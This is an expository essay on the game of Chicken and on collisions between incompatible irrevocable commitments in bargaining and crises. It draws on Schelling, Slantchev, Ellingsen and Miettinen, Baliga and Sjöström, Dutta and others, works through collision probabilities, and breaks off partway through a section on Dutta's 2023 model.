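# Brinkmanship and Collisions Between Incompatible Irrevocable Commitments

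## The game of Chicken and how two commitments collide

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Political scientists and economists use it to model disputes that nobody wants to fight out, such as strikes and nuclear crises, and biologists study the same game under the name hawk–dove. The name Chicken comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. Whoever swerves first is the "chicken" and loses.

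Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver watches. The first car can now only go straight, so the other driver must swerve or die, and the first driver wins by giving up control. But the other driver can reason the same way, and if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither car can turn and they crash.

Throwing out the steering wheel is a commitment, a step that removes a player's option to back down from a demand or attaches a penalty to using it. A commitment is irrevocable if the player cannot later undo it, whatever they are willing to give up. A player is flexible if they have not made a commitment and can still accept what the other leaves. Demands are incompatible when they add up to more than there is to divide, as when both drivers claim the whole road. A collision happens when both sides are bound to incompatible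 demands and disaster or impasse follows.

### Where the image comes from

Bertrand Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, applied the game to world politics to criticize "brinkmanship", a policy he thought the governments of both East and West had adopted. He took the word from John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State. In the game, two very fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line, and the driver who leaves the line first earns the other's contempt. Russell complained that people call the game decadent when boys risk their own lives but wise when statesmen risk the lives of hundreds of millions. He describes a contest of nerve in which both drivers keep control of their cars throughout and neither throws out the steering wheel.

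Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, took up the comparison in *On Escalation*, which the Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn* dates to 1965. The New York Review of Books review summed up his idea of escalation as a competition in risk-taking, much like the adolescents' game. Later writers usually credit the steering wheel to Kahn, but he can be credited with the image at most, because the reasoning behind it was in print by 1956. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) described a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver realises this, the other driver has to yield. Schelling, then an economist at Yale, also asked which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one.

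### The payoffs

Suppose two players can divide a surplus worth 1 if they agree. Each either commits to demanding all of it or stays flexible. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B flexible | B committed |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **A committed** | 1, 0 | −L, −L |

Two flexible players split the surplus evenly. If only one commits, that player takes everything, and the other concedes and gets 0. If both commit, each gets −L, where L is the disaster loss. For a contract worth £10 million, L = 2 means a collision leaves each side £20 million worse off than if it had given in.

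The game is Chicken only if L is greater than zero. If a collision were better than conceding, a player would do best to commit no matter what the other did. In ordinary haggling, L is close to zero. A buyer who pays the most the goods are worth to him is no better off than with no sale, so he loses nothing if the deal fails instead. Schelling pointed out that such cases are special. Outside buying and selling, the least favourable outcome a party is free to accept may be much better than stalemate.

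Neither player gains from the other's loss. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which reprints the 1956 essay, treats most conflicts as bargaining situations in which the parties share an interest in avoiding mutual damage. "Winning" in this sense means gaining by one's own values, so the rival's equal injury in a crash does not offset a player's own loss.

### Who yields?

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The table has two equilibria, the cells in which exactly one player commits. If A has committed and B is flexible, A would drop from 1 to 1/2 by giving up its commitment, and B would drop from 0 to −L by committing as well. The same holds with the roles reversed. Two flexible players are not in equilibrium, since either could move from 1/2 to 1 by committing. Two committed players are not in equilibrium either,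 because each would rather have stayed flexible and taken 0. If their commitments are irrevocable, however, neither can switch after discovering that the other has also committed.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one side yields, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. If each side counts on the equilibrium that favours it, they collide.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises between committing and staying flexible. If A commits very often, B does better to stay flexible, because committing would probably end in a crash. If A hardly ever commits, B does better to commit, because A will probably be flexible. At some frequency in between, B does equally well either way, and when both players commit at that frequency, neither can gain by changing its odds. The pattern can also arise without any individual randomising. Biologists apply it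 to populations in which a fixed share of the animals always fight and the rest always give way, so chance determines only which kind of opponent an animal meets.

Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) give an example in which two states each choose whether to escalate a crisis. Winning is worth 1, the status quo 0, submission −1 and disaster −5. (Adding one to each figure and halving the result gives the payoffs in the table with L = 2.) In the mixed equilibrium, which Slantchev considers the reasonable prediction for a meaningful crisis, each state escalates with probability 20%. Disaster follows in 4% of crises, each side submits in 16%, and the status quo survives in 64%. Both states know all the payoffs and reason correctly, but they sometimes collide because each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The collision rate depends on the size of L,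 how much a state gives up to make a commitment, and how reliably the commitment binds.

### Schelling's argument: weakness as strength

To explain why a player might want fewer options, Schelling began with a bargaining puzzle in which each side knows everything about the other. Both sides would prefer any deal within a certain range to no deal. Whatever point in that range one side insists on, the other knows it would accept less if it had to. Logic alone therefore can't determine which deal they reach, and the outcome depends on tactics. Schelling was interested in tactics that involve voluntarily and irreversibly giving up freedom of choice. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

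His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

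Schelling went on to explain that the bet is weaker than it looks. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Such a contract shifts the negotiation to the third party instead of ending it. It is irrevocable only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach, for instance because the buyer has made bets with a great many people.

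Real negotiators can commit themselves by less artificial means. Union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. The officials then cannot settle for less without losing their positions, and management faces a strike that the union can no longer call off. A government can send delegates abroad bound by a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change. In each case the negotiator is weaker in the ordinary sense, with less authority and less room to move, so the other side has to concede.

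Schelling compared this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Each party to an accident reaches a point after which it can no longer prevent the accident, and the two parties may reach that point at different times. A commitment leaves the last clear chance with the other side, and the other side fully understands this.

He also considered a case in which both sides can do this. In a culture where everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, and the bargaining is over. But suppose the two parties bargain by letter, so that the words bind when the writer signs but the other learns of them only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before the other's letter comes. In this simplest form of collision, both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

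### What a commitment needs in order to work

Slantchev requires a commitment to be observable and irreversible. Schelling's letters add a requirement of timing. A commitment that is to win the surplus must therefore meet these conditions:

- It binds: the player has really lost the option to back down, or has made retreat cost more than it is worth.
- The other side sees it and believes it.
- It arrives before the other side is bound.

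Suppose that A's commitment meets all of these conditions and B is still flexible. B knows that A cannot retreat, so it must choose between 0 and −L. It takes 0, and no collision occurs. A collision therefore requires either that B was already bound when it learned of A's commitment or that B misjudged whether A was bound.

The first depends on the verification delay d, the time between one side binding itself and the other side knowing it for certain. If letters take three days and A signs on Monday, any letter that B signs before Thursday can collide with A's. Signing first does not protect A. Slantchev states that if the opponent has already constrained his own choices, giving up one's own leads automatically to disaster.

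Ignorance can even be an advantage. Schelling noted that a party who cannot receive messages is in a strong position if the other side knows this, because no commitment the other side makes can deter him. The other side understands that only its own restraint can prevent stalemate. The unreachable party may also benefit from pretending not to know that he is unreachable, because the other side then has to fear that he will commit himself unwittingly, and may hold back from a commitment of its own.

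One side may misjudge the other because a commitment is hidden. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have built a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil. The commitment is irrevocable, but it cannot deter the Americans because they have not been told about it. A side may also disbelieve a commitment that it can see. Slantchev describes a president who cannot sign an agreement without Congress, facing a leader so used to totalitarian rule that he thinks the constraint is an excuse. The leader holds out for a concession that the president has no power to make, and if he stakes his own position on getting it, both are bound.

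Some devices satisfy the timing condition automatically, because the first commitment makes the second impossible. Schelling suggested, not quite seriously, that the right of way in traffic might go to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured against every contingency. That driver has no incentive to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. The other driver cannot do the same, because no company will insure him once the first driver has a policy. Most commitments lack this property. For example, A's promise to its voters does not stop B from making one to its own.

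Schelling observed that recognizing the possibility of a collision also deters people from making commitments. A player who knows that the other may be signing a letter at this moment has a reason not to sign. The mixed equilibrium quantifies this effect. In it, players commit only some of the time, so collisions are less frequent but still occur.

### Outcomes that resemble a collision

A bluffer threatens to stand firm but is not bound to do so. If the other side does not believe the threat, the bluffer backs down and loses the surplus and perhaps some credibility, but there is no disaster. But observers, and sometimes the players themselves, cannot tell a bluff from a commitment beforehand. Schelling's house buyer may feel firmly resolved because he is convinced that the seller will give in, and may not know what he would do if the seller refused.

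An impasse can also follow from a single commitment. If a union binds itself to a wage that would bankrupt the employer, the employer refuses even though it has made no commitment itself. The union has misjudged what the employer could accept, and better information about commitments would not have prevented the impasse.

War by accident starts with a malfunction, whereas a collision can happen when both commitments do exactly what their makers built them to do. During tense years of the Cold War, the United States kept a large part of its bomber force in the air. By Slantchev's account, the bombers would in a crisis have proceeded automatically towards their targets, mostly in the Soviet Union, unless ordered to turn back. A communications failure could therefore have started a war after the two governments had already settled the crisis. Planners changed the procedure so that crews flew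 to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home if no attack order came. Automatic warning systems carry a similar danger, since a system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite.

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster, which neither side fully controls, to make the other side give way. Russell used the word almost interchangeably with the game of Chicken, but the difference affects the odds of disaster. In brinkmanship, both sides can still back down, and chance determines whether disaster strikes before one of them does. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Once both sides have irrevocably committed to incompatible demands, chance no longer affects the outcome.

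### When only one side can commit

Research on artificial intelligence has taken up the favourable half of this argument. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme for building machines that cooperate with people and with one another. It uses Chicken to show why talk may not be enough. A driver can announce that he will go straight, but the other can pretend not to hear or believe him. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the paper argues, the other's best response is to swerve, which averts disaster. The paper's payoffs match those in the table when L = 1/2 and 1/2 is added to every entry.

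The claim is correct for one player whose commitment is binding and visible and whose opponent is flexible. The text does not extend it to two players who can both use the device. Dafoe and colleagues come closer to this problem elsewhere in the paper. They note that the ability to commit can support threats as well as promises, and they ask whether multilateral devices such as contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent, favour cooperation more than devices that one party can trigger alone.

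In Slantchev's crisis game, only one state can burn its bridges before the crisis begins, and the other sees it do so. The result depends heavily on this restriction. With the table's payoffs, the state with this option expects 0.4 from the mixed equilibrium but gets 1 by burning its bridge, so it burns the bridge and the other side gives in. The risk of disaster falls from 4% to zero. Suppose instead that both states have the option and must decide at the same moment. If only one burns its bridge, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets −2. If neither does, they play the original game, worth 0.4 to each. This earlier choice is itself a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each state burns its bridge about 23% of the time, and the total risk of disaster, including disasters in crises where neither does, is 1 in 13, or nearly 8%, almost double the 4% risk when neither state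 has the option.

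## How often irrevocable commitments collide: cost, reliability and the size of the disaster

The 4% risk of disaster in Slantchev's crisis game assumes that L = 2, that escalation costs nothing and that a state that decides to escalate always succeeds in doing so. The risk is different for two firms negotiating a contract, or for two governments that may be unable to bind themselves to their promises. Calculating it also requires the commitment cost c, which is the cost of attempting a commitment as a share of the surplus, and the success probability q, which is the chance that an attempt binds the player.

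Ellingsen and Miettinen worked out the effects of c and q in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). They built on Schelling's idea and on the first formal model of it, which the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1982. In the simplest version of their game, two players divide a surplus of 1. Each player, without seeing the other's choice, either stays flexible or pays c to try to commit to some share. The payoffs follow the Chicken table with L = 0, except that if only one player ends up bound, that player gets the share it demanded and the other gets the rest. Apart from the cost of the attempt, a collision is therefore no worse than conceding everything.

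### Why only the extreme demand survives

Sensible players might both commit to exactly half. If commitment is free, neither can then do better, because a higher demand would only cause a collision. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022, in a volume edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman) reports general proofs from 2009 that when commitments cost nothing, never fail and last forever, every equilibrium of the original bargaining game survives as a possible outcome, including the efficient ones.

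This result no longer holds if there is even a tiny cost. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) explains why most clearly, although its own subject is a repeated game in which moderate demands return. The argument uses strict dominance. One choice strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A rational player never makes a strictly dominated choice, so an opponent who knows the player is rational can rule that choice out.

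The argument begins with demands of half or less. Suppose A thinks of committing to 0.5.

- If B is flexible, A gets 0.5 with or without the commitment.
- If B has committed to 0.5, A again gets 0.5 either way.
- If B has committed to 0.7, a flexible A gets 0.3, while a committed A collides with B and gets nothing.

In all of these cases A does better by staying flexible and saving c. The same reasoning disposes of any smaller demand.

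A now knows that B will either stay flexible or demand more than half. Suppose A considers demanding 0.7. Any two demands above half collide, so asking for 0.7 is no safer than asking for everything. Pei compares this demand with a gamble in which A commits to everything with probability 0.7 and stays flexible with probability 0.3. Against a flexible B, the gamble brings an average of 0.85 before costs, compared with 0.7 for the moderate demand. Against a committed B, A bears the cost of a useless commitment only 70% of the time and otherwise accepts whatever B leaves. The gamble is better in both cases, so A never demands 0.7. A's only remaining choices are to demand everything or stay flexible.

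If commitments sometimes fail, there is always some chance that B will turn out to be flexible. The size of A's demand matters only in that case, so A should ask for the most that a flexible B would accept.

Miettinen points out that this kind of elimination assumes less about what players know of each other than equilibrium analysis usually does. But it does assume that neither player sees the other's attempt in time to react. If B could see A's attempt first, A would do better to leave B a share worth protecting. People also may not reason this way. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025, *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*) found that participants in a related laboratory game mostly committed to nearly even splits.

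### When commitments never fail

If q = 1, Ellingsen and Miettinen find the same three equilibria as in Chicken. In two of them, one player takes everything, and in the third, both players randomise and often collide.

In the third outcome, let x be the chance that B ends up bound. If B is flexible, being bound gets A 1 instead of 1/2. If B is bound, A gets 0 either way. Being bound is therefore worth (1 − x)/2 to A on average. A is willing to randomise only if this equals the cost of committing, c, so x = 1 − 2c. By symmetry, the chance that A ends up bound is also 1 − 2c.

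When commitment costs 10% of the surplus (c = 0.1), each side commits 80% of the time and they collide 64% of the time. When it costs 1% (c = 0.01), each commits 98% of the time and they collide 96% of the time. Each side's expected payoff equals c, so a lower cost leaves both with less. At c = 0.01, the two sides together keep, on average, 2% of what they could have divided.

The collision rate is so high because collisions do the players so little harm. When an opponent demands everything, a player who collides with them loses only the cost of the attempt to commit. If that cost is low, the attempt is worthwhile unless the other side is almost certain to commit.

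In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) conclude from a game of this kind that the only workable alternative to damaging conflict is a strongly unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other. The two sides cannot reach an efficient compromise even though they are free to pay each other.

### When commitments sometimes fail

If each side's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, independently of the other's, the two sides collide with probability at most q². But unreliability also removes the two outcomes in which one side peacefully gives way, so unreliable commitments may not be less dangerous.

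If q = 1 and B is certain to commit, A may as well stay flexible and save its money. If q = 0.9, B's attempt fails one time in ten, and A can then take the whole surplus if it has committed itself. The other nine times, A gets nothing whether or not it has committed. A cheap attempt is therefore worth making even against an opponent who always tries to commit.

An attempt now binds only with probability q, so it is worth q(1 − x)/2 before costs. B ends up bound with probability at most q. If c is below q(1 − q)/2, attempting is therefore better than not attempting whatever B does, so both sides always attempt. This is the only possible outcome, and its collision probability is q². This result is the best known from the 2008 paper.

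At q = 0.9, the critical cost is 0.045 and the collision probability is 81%. At q = 0.5, the critical cost is 0.125 and the collision probability is 25%. At q = 0.99, the players collide 98% of the time, but only if an attempt costs less than about half a percent of the surplus. Above the critical cost, there is again an equilibrium in which both players randomise, and each ends up bound with probability 1 − 2c/q. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, they collide about 60% of the time.

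Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic theories of conflict, apply the same argument to two states disputing territory. A state can refuse a demand and fight, so the largest demand it will accept leaves it with exactly what it would expect from a war. If the cost of attempting a commitment is low enough, both states make this demand and war breaks out with probability q². The critical cost is q(1 − q) times what a successful claimant gains over the status quo. In the worked examples above, that gain is one half.

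The prediction relies on strong assumptions. Miettinen observes that an impasse is almost certain when commitments hardly ever fail and cost very little, but he considers such nearly perfect commitment power as unlikely as perfect commitment power. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, objects that the model takes q as given, so an outrageous demand is as likely to hold as a mild one. If players can pay to back down, a larger demand may make the other side more likely to stand firm, and in some versions of Dutta's model this eliminates disagreement.

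### Adding a disaster

The q² result holds for haggling, where the disaster loss L is zero. The calculation here adds L to Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model and is not one of their results.

The elimination argument still works. Any two demands above half collide, and the players suffer the same loss whether they demanded 0.7 or everything. But being bound is no longer harmless when the other side is bound too. If B is flexible, A still gains a half by being bound. If B is bound, A now loses L by being bound, because it gets −L instead of 0. An attempt therefore pays when

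q × [(1 − x)/2 − xL] > c.

In the symmetric equilibrium, where both sides behave alike, each side ends up bound with probability x, the smaller of q and

(1 − 2c/q) / (1 + 2L).

The probability of a collision is x², where x is the probability that each side becomes committed. If the cost c is at least half the reliability q, nobody attempts a commitment and there are no collisions. Setting the size of the disaster, L, to 0 gives the results for the original game. Setting L = 2, q = 1 and c = 0 gives each side a 20% chance of becoming committed and a collision rate of 4%, as in Slantchev's crisis.

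The table shows the collision probability for commitments that succeed 90% of the time.

| Disaster loss L | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 81% | 81% |
| 1/2 | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 0.17% | 0.26% | 0.28% |

Lowering the cost of commitment raises the odds of a collision in every row where the players still randomise, but fear of disaster limits the increase. With L = 1, cutting the cost from 10% to 1% of the surplus raises the collision rate by more than half. Cutting it further, almost to zero, adds only half a percentage point. The rate cannot exceed 1/(1 + 2L)², which is 11% for L = 1, however low the cost.

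Greater reliability also stops raising the collision rate after a point. When L = 1 and attempts are nearly free, that point is a success probability, q, of one third. The collision rate is q² below that point and stays at 11% above it, because each side attempts less often as reliability rises and still ends up bound one third of the time. Each side attempts two thirds of the time if attempts succeed half the time, but only 37% of the time if they succeed 90% of the time.

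Even a small disaster overturns the q² result for reliable commitments. With q = 0.9 and nearly free attempts, both sides always attempt only if L is at most 1/18, or about 6% of the surplus, which is roughly £560,000 for a contract worth £10 million. With q = 0.99, the limit is about half a percent of the surplus. The prediction that reliable commitments nearly always collide therefore applies to disputes in which an impasse is hardly worse than giving in, and not to a long strike or a war.

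A bigger disaster happens less often but does more damage when it does. As c approaches 0, the average loss from collisions, L times x², is greatest at L = 1/2, where each side loses an eighth of the surplus. It falls to a ninth at L = 1 and to about 2.5% at L = 9. Each player's expected payoff rises as the disaster gets worse, from a quarter of the surplus at L = 1/2 to a third at L = 1 and 47% at L = 9, close to the half it would get if neither could commit.

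On these figures, making the disaster worse benefits both players, but only if they play the symmetric equilibrium and judge each other's odds correctly.

### What the low figures depend on

A disaster loss also brings back the equilibria in which one side always gives way and collisions never happen. With q = 0.9 and an attempt cost near zero, these equilibria return once L exceeds 1/18.

Two parties with an established order of precedence may behave like this. But if A and B each expect the other to yield, they collide with probability q². The same technology and disaster loss can therefore produce a collision rate of zero or 81%, depending on what the parties expect of each other.

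The symmetric equilibrium avoids the question of who yields, but it requires each player to have very accurate beliefs about the chance that the other is bound. Take L = 9, q = 0.9 and a negligible cost. A player breaks even on an attempt when that chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%. If each thinks the chance is only 4%, the expected gain from being bound is 0.48 and the expected loss is 0.36, so both attempt every time. They then collide 81% of the time, almost 300 times the rate in equilibrium. If each thinks the chance is 6%, neither makes an attempt and they never collide.

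The equilibrium also gives strange results when the two sides differ. A player randomises only if it is indifferent between its options, so its opponent's chance of committing has to be set by the player's own losses. If A would lose nine times the surplus in a collision, B would lose only as much as the surplus, and attempts to commit are nearly free, B ends up bound 5% of the time and A 33%. The side with far more to lose therefore commits over six times as often. The economist Frederik Zeuthen argued the opposite in 1930. As Miettinen summarises him, the party with less to lose from conflict and more to gain from success is more willing to insist. Zeuthen's view seems much closer to how disputes usually go, which is a reason not to rely on the randomising equilibrium when the parties are unequal.

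### When each side's costs are private

The difficulty over who yields arises partly because both players know all the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) drop this assumption in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. In their model, two players share a disputed territory, and each can irrevocably order its forces across the dividing line to claim more.

If nobody challenges, the line stays where it is. If one player challenges, the other sees the claim and either concedes or fights. If both challenge, their commitments are incompatible and they go to war. A challenger claims the most that the other side would concede without fighting. Challenging has drawbacks, including the use of troops, sanctions and lost goodwill, but it may bring political benefits at home. Each player knows how these balance out for itself but not for the other.

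Baliga and Sjöström give the border war between China and India as an example. Both countries began moving forces into remote and mostly unoccupied mountains in 1958 and 1959. According to Baliga and Sjöström, neither country wanted a war but neither could back down, and the two fought in October and November 1962. Mao was struggling with the results of collectivised agriculture, and Nehru faced criticism at home for having befriended China. Each leader probably had a poor understanding of the pressure on the other.

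Private costs can eliminate multiple equilibria. Suppose the range of possible costs is so wide that some players would always challenge and others never would. A player who would hold back only if certain that the other side will challenge then challenges too, because the other side might be of the kind that never does. Repeating this argument for players with slightly higher costs, and a matching one for players at the other end of the range, eventually determines what everyone does. Each player challenges if its cost is below a certain cutoff, so wars happen when both players' costs turn out to be low.

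In this model the risk of war can be small even though commitments never fail, but in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game conflict becomes almost certain as q approaches 1.

When the players are alike, the risk of war first rises and then falls as war becomes more costly. A higher cost discourages challenges because an accidental war would be worse, but it also encourages them because the other side will concede more to avoid war. The second effect is stronger while the cost is low. Once a challenged player would already surrender everything, raising the cost further can't increase the concession, so only the deterrent effect remains.

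In one of the paper's examples, each player holds half of the territory, and losing land matters three times as much as gaining the same amount. Gaining the other half is worth 0.25, and losing one's own half is a loss of 0.75. The costs of challenging are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and moving first brings no military advantage. If war has a cost of 0.5 for each side, on top of any territory it loses, each challenges 20% of the time and the risk of war is 4%. Baliga and Sjöström's formulas give a risk of about 2% whether the cost of war is 0.25 or 1.

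At the turning point of 0.5, war is exactly as bad as surrendering everything, so L in the Chicken table is zero. Below 0.5, L is negative because a player would rather fight than give up all its land. These disputes are not yet Chicken, and making war more terrible makes collisions more likely in them. The falling collision rates in the table above are consistent with this result because they all start from L = 0. The game in *Causes of War* stays in the range below the turning point, since each side would rather fight than get nothing. When Baliga and Sjöström make costs private in that game, a rise in the cost of fighting makes war more likely.

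Private costs also reduce the effect of small misjudgements. Suppose war costs 1 in the example, and each side underestimates the other's chance of challenging by one percentage point. The risk of war rises from about 2.0% to 2.3%, because the mistake only changes the decisions of players whose costs are close to the cutoff.

But this stability requires uncertainty about costs that is large relative to the stakes. If war costs more than 1.25 in the example, the equilibrium is no longer unique, and equilibria in which one side never challenges reappear. When the harm from disaster far exceeds the uncertainty about the players' costs, they again have to guess who will yield. Players also still need to know the distribution of costs, even if they don't know the other side's actual cost.

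### When fear provokes a challenge and when it deters one

A player who expects the other side to stand firm has a reason to give way in Chicken, but a reason to act first in other conflicts. The paper by Baliga and Sjöström covers both cases and distinguishes them by whether a player gains more from a challenge when the other side is also challenging or when it is not.

The table applies their formulas to the same example. It shows what a player gains by challenging instead of waiting, before subtracting the player's private cost.

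| Cost of war | Chance that a lone challenger wins a war | Gain if the other side challenges | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | −0.50 | 0.25 |

In the top row, moving first brings no military advantage. A player that expects its opponent to challenge gains nothing by challenging too, so fear deters it from doing so.

In the middle row, war does little damage and moving first is a great advantage. A player that waits and is then challenged has only a 10% chance of winning, so fighting is no better for it than surrendering everything. If it challenges too, it fights on equal terms, so its reason to challenge grows with the chance that the other player will.

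In the bottom row, the first-mover advantage is just as great, but fear deters again because war is so costly that surrender is better. In this example, once war costs more than 0.25, fear never provokes a challenge, however large the first-mover advantage.

The middle row also depends on players caring more about keeping their own land than about taking the other side's. If they see the territory as indivisible, perhaps as a matter of national prestige, each additional piece is worth more the closer it brings them to having everything. In that case, fear always deters in this model.

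These results apply to challenges that the other side can still answer by conceding. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström also consider direct attacks, which start a war whatever the other side does. If striking first brings an advantage, a few aggressive players can cause everyone else to attack. Players who prefer peace but have relatively little to lose from attacking strike first for fear of meeting an aggressor, which gives more reluctant players a reason to strike as well. Under some conditions, war is certain even though the chance of meeting a true aggressor is close to zero. This differs from a collision of commitments because the players are trying to avoid being caught unprepared, not to force a concession.

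The distinction matters for a player who can reduce its own losses in advance, such as by building missile defences. This backfires in the randomising equilibrium of Chicken. If A cuts its disaster loss from 9 to 1, the chance that B ends up bound must rise from 5% to 33% to keep A indifferent. In the cases where fear deters in the 2019 model, the same investment helps A. If A would have surrendered everything, it is now more willing to challenge, and B becomes more cautious. If A would have surrendered only part of its land, it now surrenders less, so B has less to gain from a challenge.

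When fear of being challenged makes a side more likely to challenge, investing in better defences can still hurt A. If A would surrender everything when challenged, better defences make A more likely to challenge. B knows this, so B becomes more likely to challenge too.

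## Commitments that can be withdrawn at a price, and bargaining that repeats

In February 2015 a new Greek government began negotiating its debts with the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund. On 15 May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told the public there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that gave Greece an €86 billion rescue package in return for pension cuts and a freer labour market. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, notes that the deal broke almost all of the "red lines" Tsipras had announced.

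A revoking cost is what a player loses by backing down from a commitment. A leader may lose votes, a union official may lose his job, and in many cultures a negotiator who gives way loses face. A player whose revoking cost is lower than the loss from an impasse can still back down, so two incompatible commitments need not end in a collision. The models in the previous section do not allow this choice, because an attempt to commit either binds the player completely or fails by chance.

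### Finding out too late whether retreat is possible

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model has two stages. In the first, two players each announce a demand without seeing the other's. Each player then learns its own cost of revoking its demand, but not the other's. If the demands are incompatible, each player decides in the second stage whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves, and it incurs its revoking cost if it accepts. If both stick, there is an impasse and both get nothing.

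In the simplest version, the revoking cost is either zero or greater than the whole surplus. A player with the high cost will never back down, so the chance of drawing it serves as the success probability q. Dutta's 2011 paper changes the model so that two players who both back down meet halfway between their demands, whereas Crawford fixed the terms of compromise in advance.

Suppose q = 0.2 and both players plan to ask for half. In Dutta's version, A can do better by asking for 0.65. If B's revoking cost turns out to be zero, B will accept, because holding out for half would bring nothing if A could not retreat. There are then four possibilities:

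- Only A is bound (16%). B concedes and A gets 0.65.
- Neither is bound (64%). They meet halfway and A gets 0.575.
- Only B is bound (16%). A retreats at no cost and gets 0.5.
- Both are bound (4%). There is an impasse and A gets nothing.

A gets 0.552 on average, more than the half it would have had for certain. With q = 0.8, the same demand would bring A only 0.207, because both players would be bound 64% of the time.

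Dutta proves that if q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. For any q, at least one equilibrium has an impasse probability of q², the same as for cheap, unreliable commitments when the disaster loss is zero. Impasse can occur even though the players understand the game and make no mistakes, because each gambles on being unable to retreat when the other can, and sometimes neither can retreat.

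Tatur studies the limiting case where commitments almost never hold. Both sides still try to commit, their demands are slightly incompatible, and they almost always compromise. Neither asks for much more, because an opponent free to compromise would then insist on its own demand instead. If two risk-neutral parties bargain equally well but one is three times as likely to be bound by its commitment, Tatur's formula gives that party about three quarters of the surplus, even when both chances are tiny. German wage talks often follow the same sequence of demand and compromise. In Baden-Württemberg in 2015, the union IG Metall asked for a rise of 5.5%, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%.

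### When both sides can see the cost of retreat

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) removes the uncertainty by letting both players know both revoking costs from the start. Each player's cost rises with the size of the concession. If their demands are incompatible, the model assigns them the outcome of a further negotiation that takes these costs into account. Under certain assumptions about the costs, the model has only one equilibrium, in which the players divide the whole surplus without an impasse. A player whose cost rises more steeply gets a larger share. Schelling's claim that weakness can be strength therefore holds in this model without any collisions.

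In a 2011 paper, Dutta considers a case between these two. Neither player knows the revoking costs when making its demand, but both learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides took their positions, nobody could be sure how public opinion would move. Hazare then attracted unprecedented support, so he would have lost a great deal of credibility by retreating. Everyone could see this from rallies and opinion polls, and the government backed down.

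Players can still reach an impasse even if they learn the costs in time. When the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, an impasse is possible even if both players face the same cost. But if intermediate costs are also possible and each player sees the costs with a small error, no equilibrium leads to an impasse when both face the same cost. Whenever the demands are incompatible and one is clearly higher, either both players stick to their demands or the player with the higher demand gives way. Each player therefore wants to demand less than the other, and they undercut each other until the demands are compatible.

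If the two costs are independent, Dutta shows that an impasse is possible only when low costs of backing down are more common than they would be under a uniform distribution. This fits the example with q = 0.2, where A's ambitious demand was worth making because B would probably be able to give in.

Once both players have made incompatible demands, there may be two equilibria, one in which A gives way and one in which B does. With perfect information, players could choose between them without regard to how much each demanded, and an extreme demand would then carry no extra risk. The small errors make each player slightly uncertain about what the other has seen, and this uncertainty ties the choice to the demands. Dutta gives an example in which impasse returns when the errors are removed.

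### How an extreme demand hardens the other side

The effect of a demand's size is clearest in a model with no uncertainty about costs. In the simplest case in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) assumes that a player incurs a cost of k for each unit it concedes. If A and B each demand 0.6 of a surplus of 1, their demands exceed the surplus by 0.2. A player who gives way gets the 0.4 that the other has left, minus a cost of 0.2k. If an impasse is worth 0, conceding is better when k is below 2.

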